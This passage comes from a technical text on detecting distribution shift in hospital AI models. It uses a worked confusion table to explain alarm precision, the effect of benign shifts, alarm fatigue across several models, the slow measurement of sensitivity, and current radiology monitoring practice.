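Benchmarks often contain about as many shifted batches as stable ones, whereas harmful shifts in a working system are rare. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 90% of harmful weeks and in 5% of all other weeks, and that 2% of weeks are harmful, or about one a year. In 1,000 weeks, it gives these results:

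| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful weeks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other weeks | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. In a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and other weeks, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. To make half of its alarms real, the hospital would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.8% without losing sensitivity.

The 27% figure is optimistic if the 5% false-alarm rate comes from unshifted data. Suppose that benign shifts affect another 10% of weeks and that the detector raises an alarm in half of them, roughly as several detectors did in the comparison on tabular data. The 100 weeks with benign shifts then produce 50 false alarms and the 880 stable weeks produce 44, so 18 of 112 alarms are real, or 16%.

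A precision of 27% may still be acceptable for a single model, because the hospital would investigate only three or four alarms a year, and one of them would be real. If it monitored 17 algorithms this way, it would face about 59 alarms a year, about 16 of them real. If each investigation required 100 confirmed diagnoses, the hospital would need 5,900 diagnoses a year. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many alarms start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

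Weeks without an alarm are more informative in this example. Only 2 of these 933 weeks (0.2%) are harmful, compared with 2% of all weeks. But this assumes that the detector catches 90% of harmful weeks. A detector that checks only inputs or outputs cannot do that if much of the harm comes from concept shift.

Hospitals can rarely replace the figures in this example with their own. Cook and colleagues do not report the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of their distribution tests. Seheult and colleagues count and explain their alarms on single samples, but their rule for whole batches never produced an alarm that they could evaluate. Eck and colleagues could check every alarm against real sales, but had no harmful change to detect.

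Few hospitals use statistical detectors of distribution shift. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. They most often monitored a product by comparing its results with the radiologists' reports by hand, some time afterwards. Automated statistical methods were much rarer, and most of the projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The radiologists said they lacked time and staff for monitoring, and that vendors did not always give them a clear procedure.

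Measuring these rates also requires labels from weeks without an alarm, because a hospital that investigates only alarms never learns which harmful weeks the detector missed. Sensitivity is especially slow to measure. A hospital with one harmful week a year would need a decade to observe ten. If the detector caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Ten hospitals that monitored the same product in the same way could collect as much evidence in a year if harmful events at different sites were independent.
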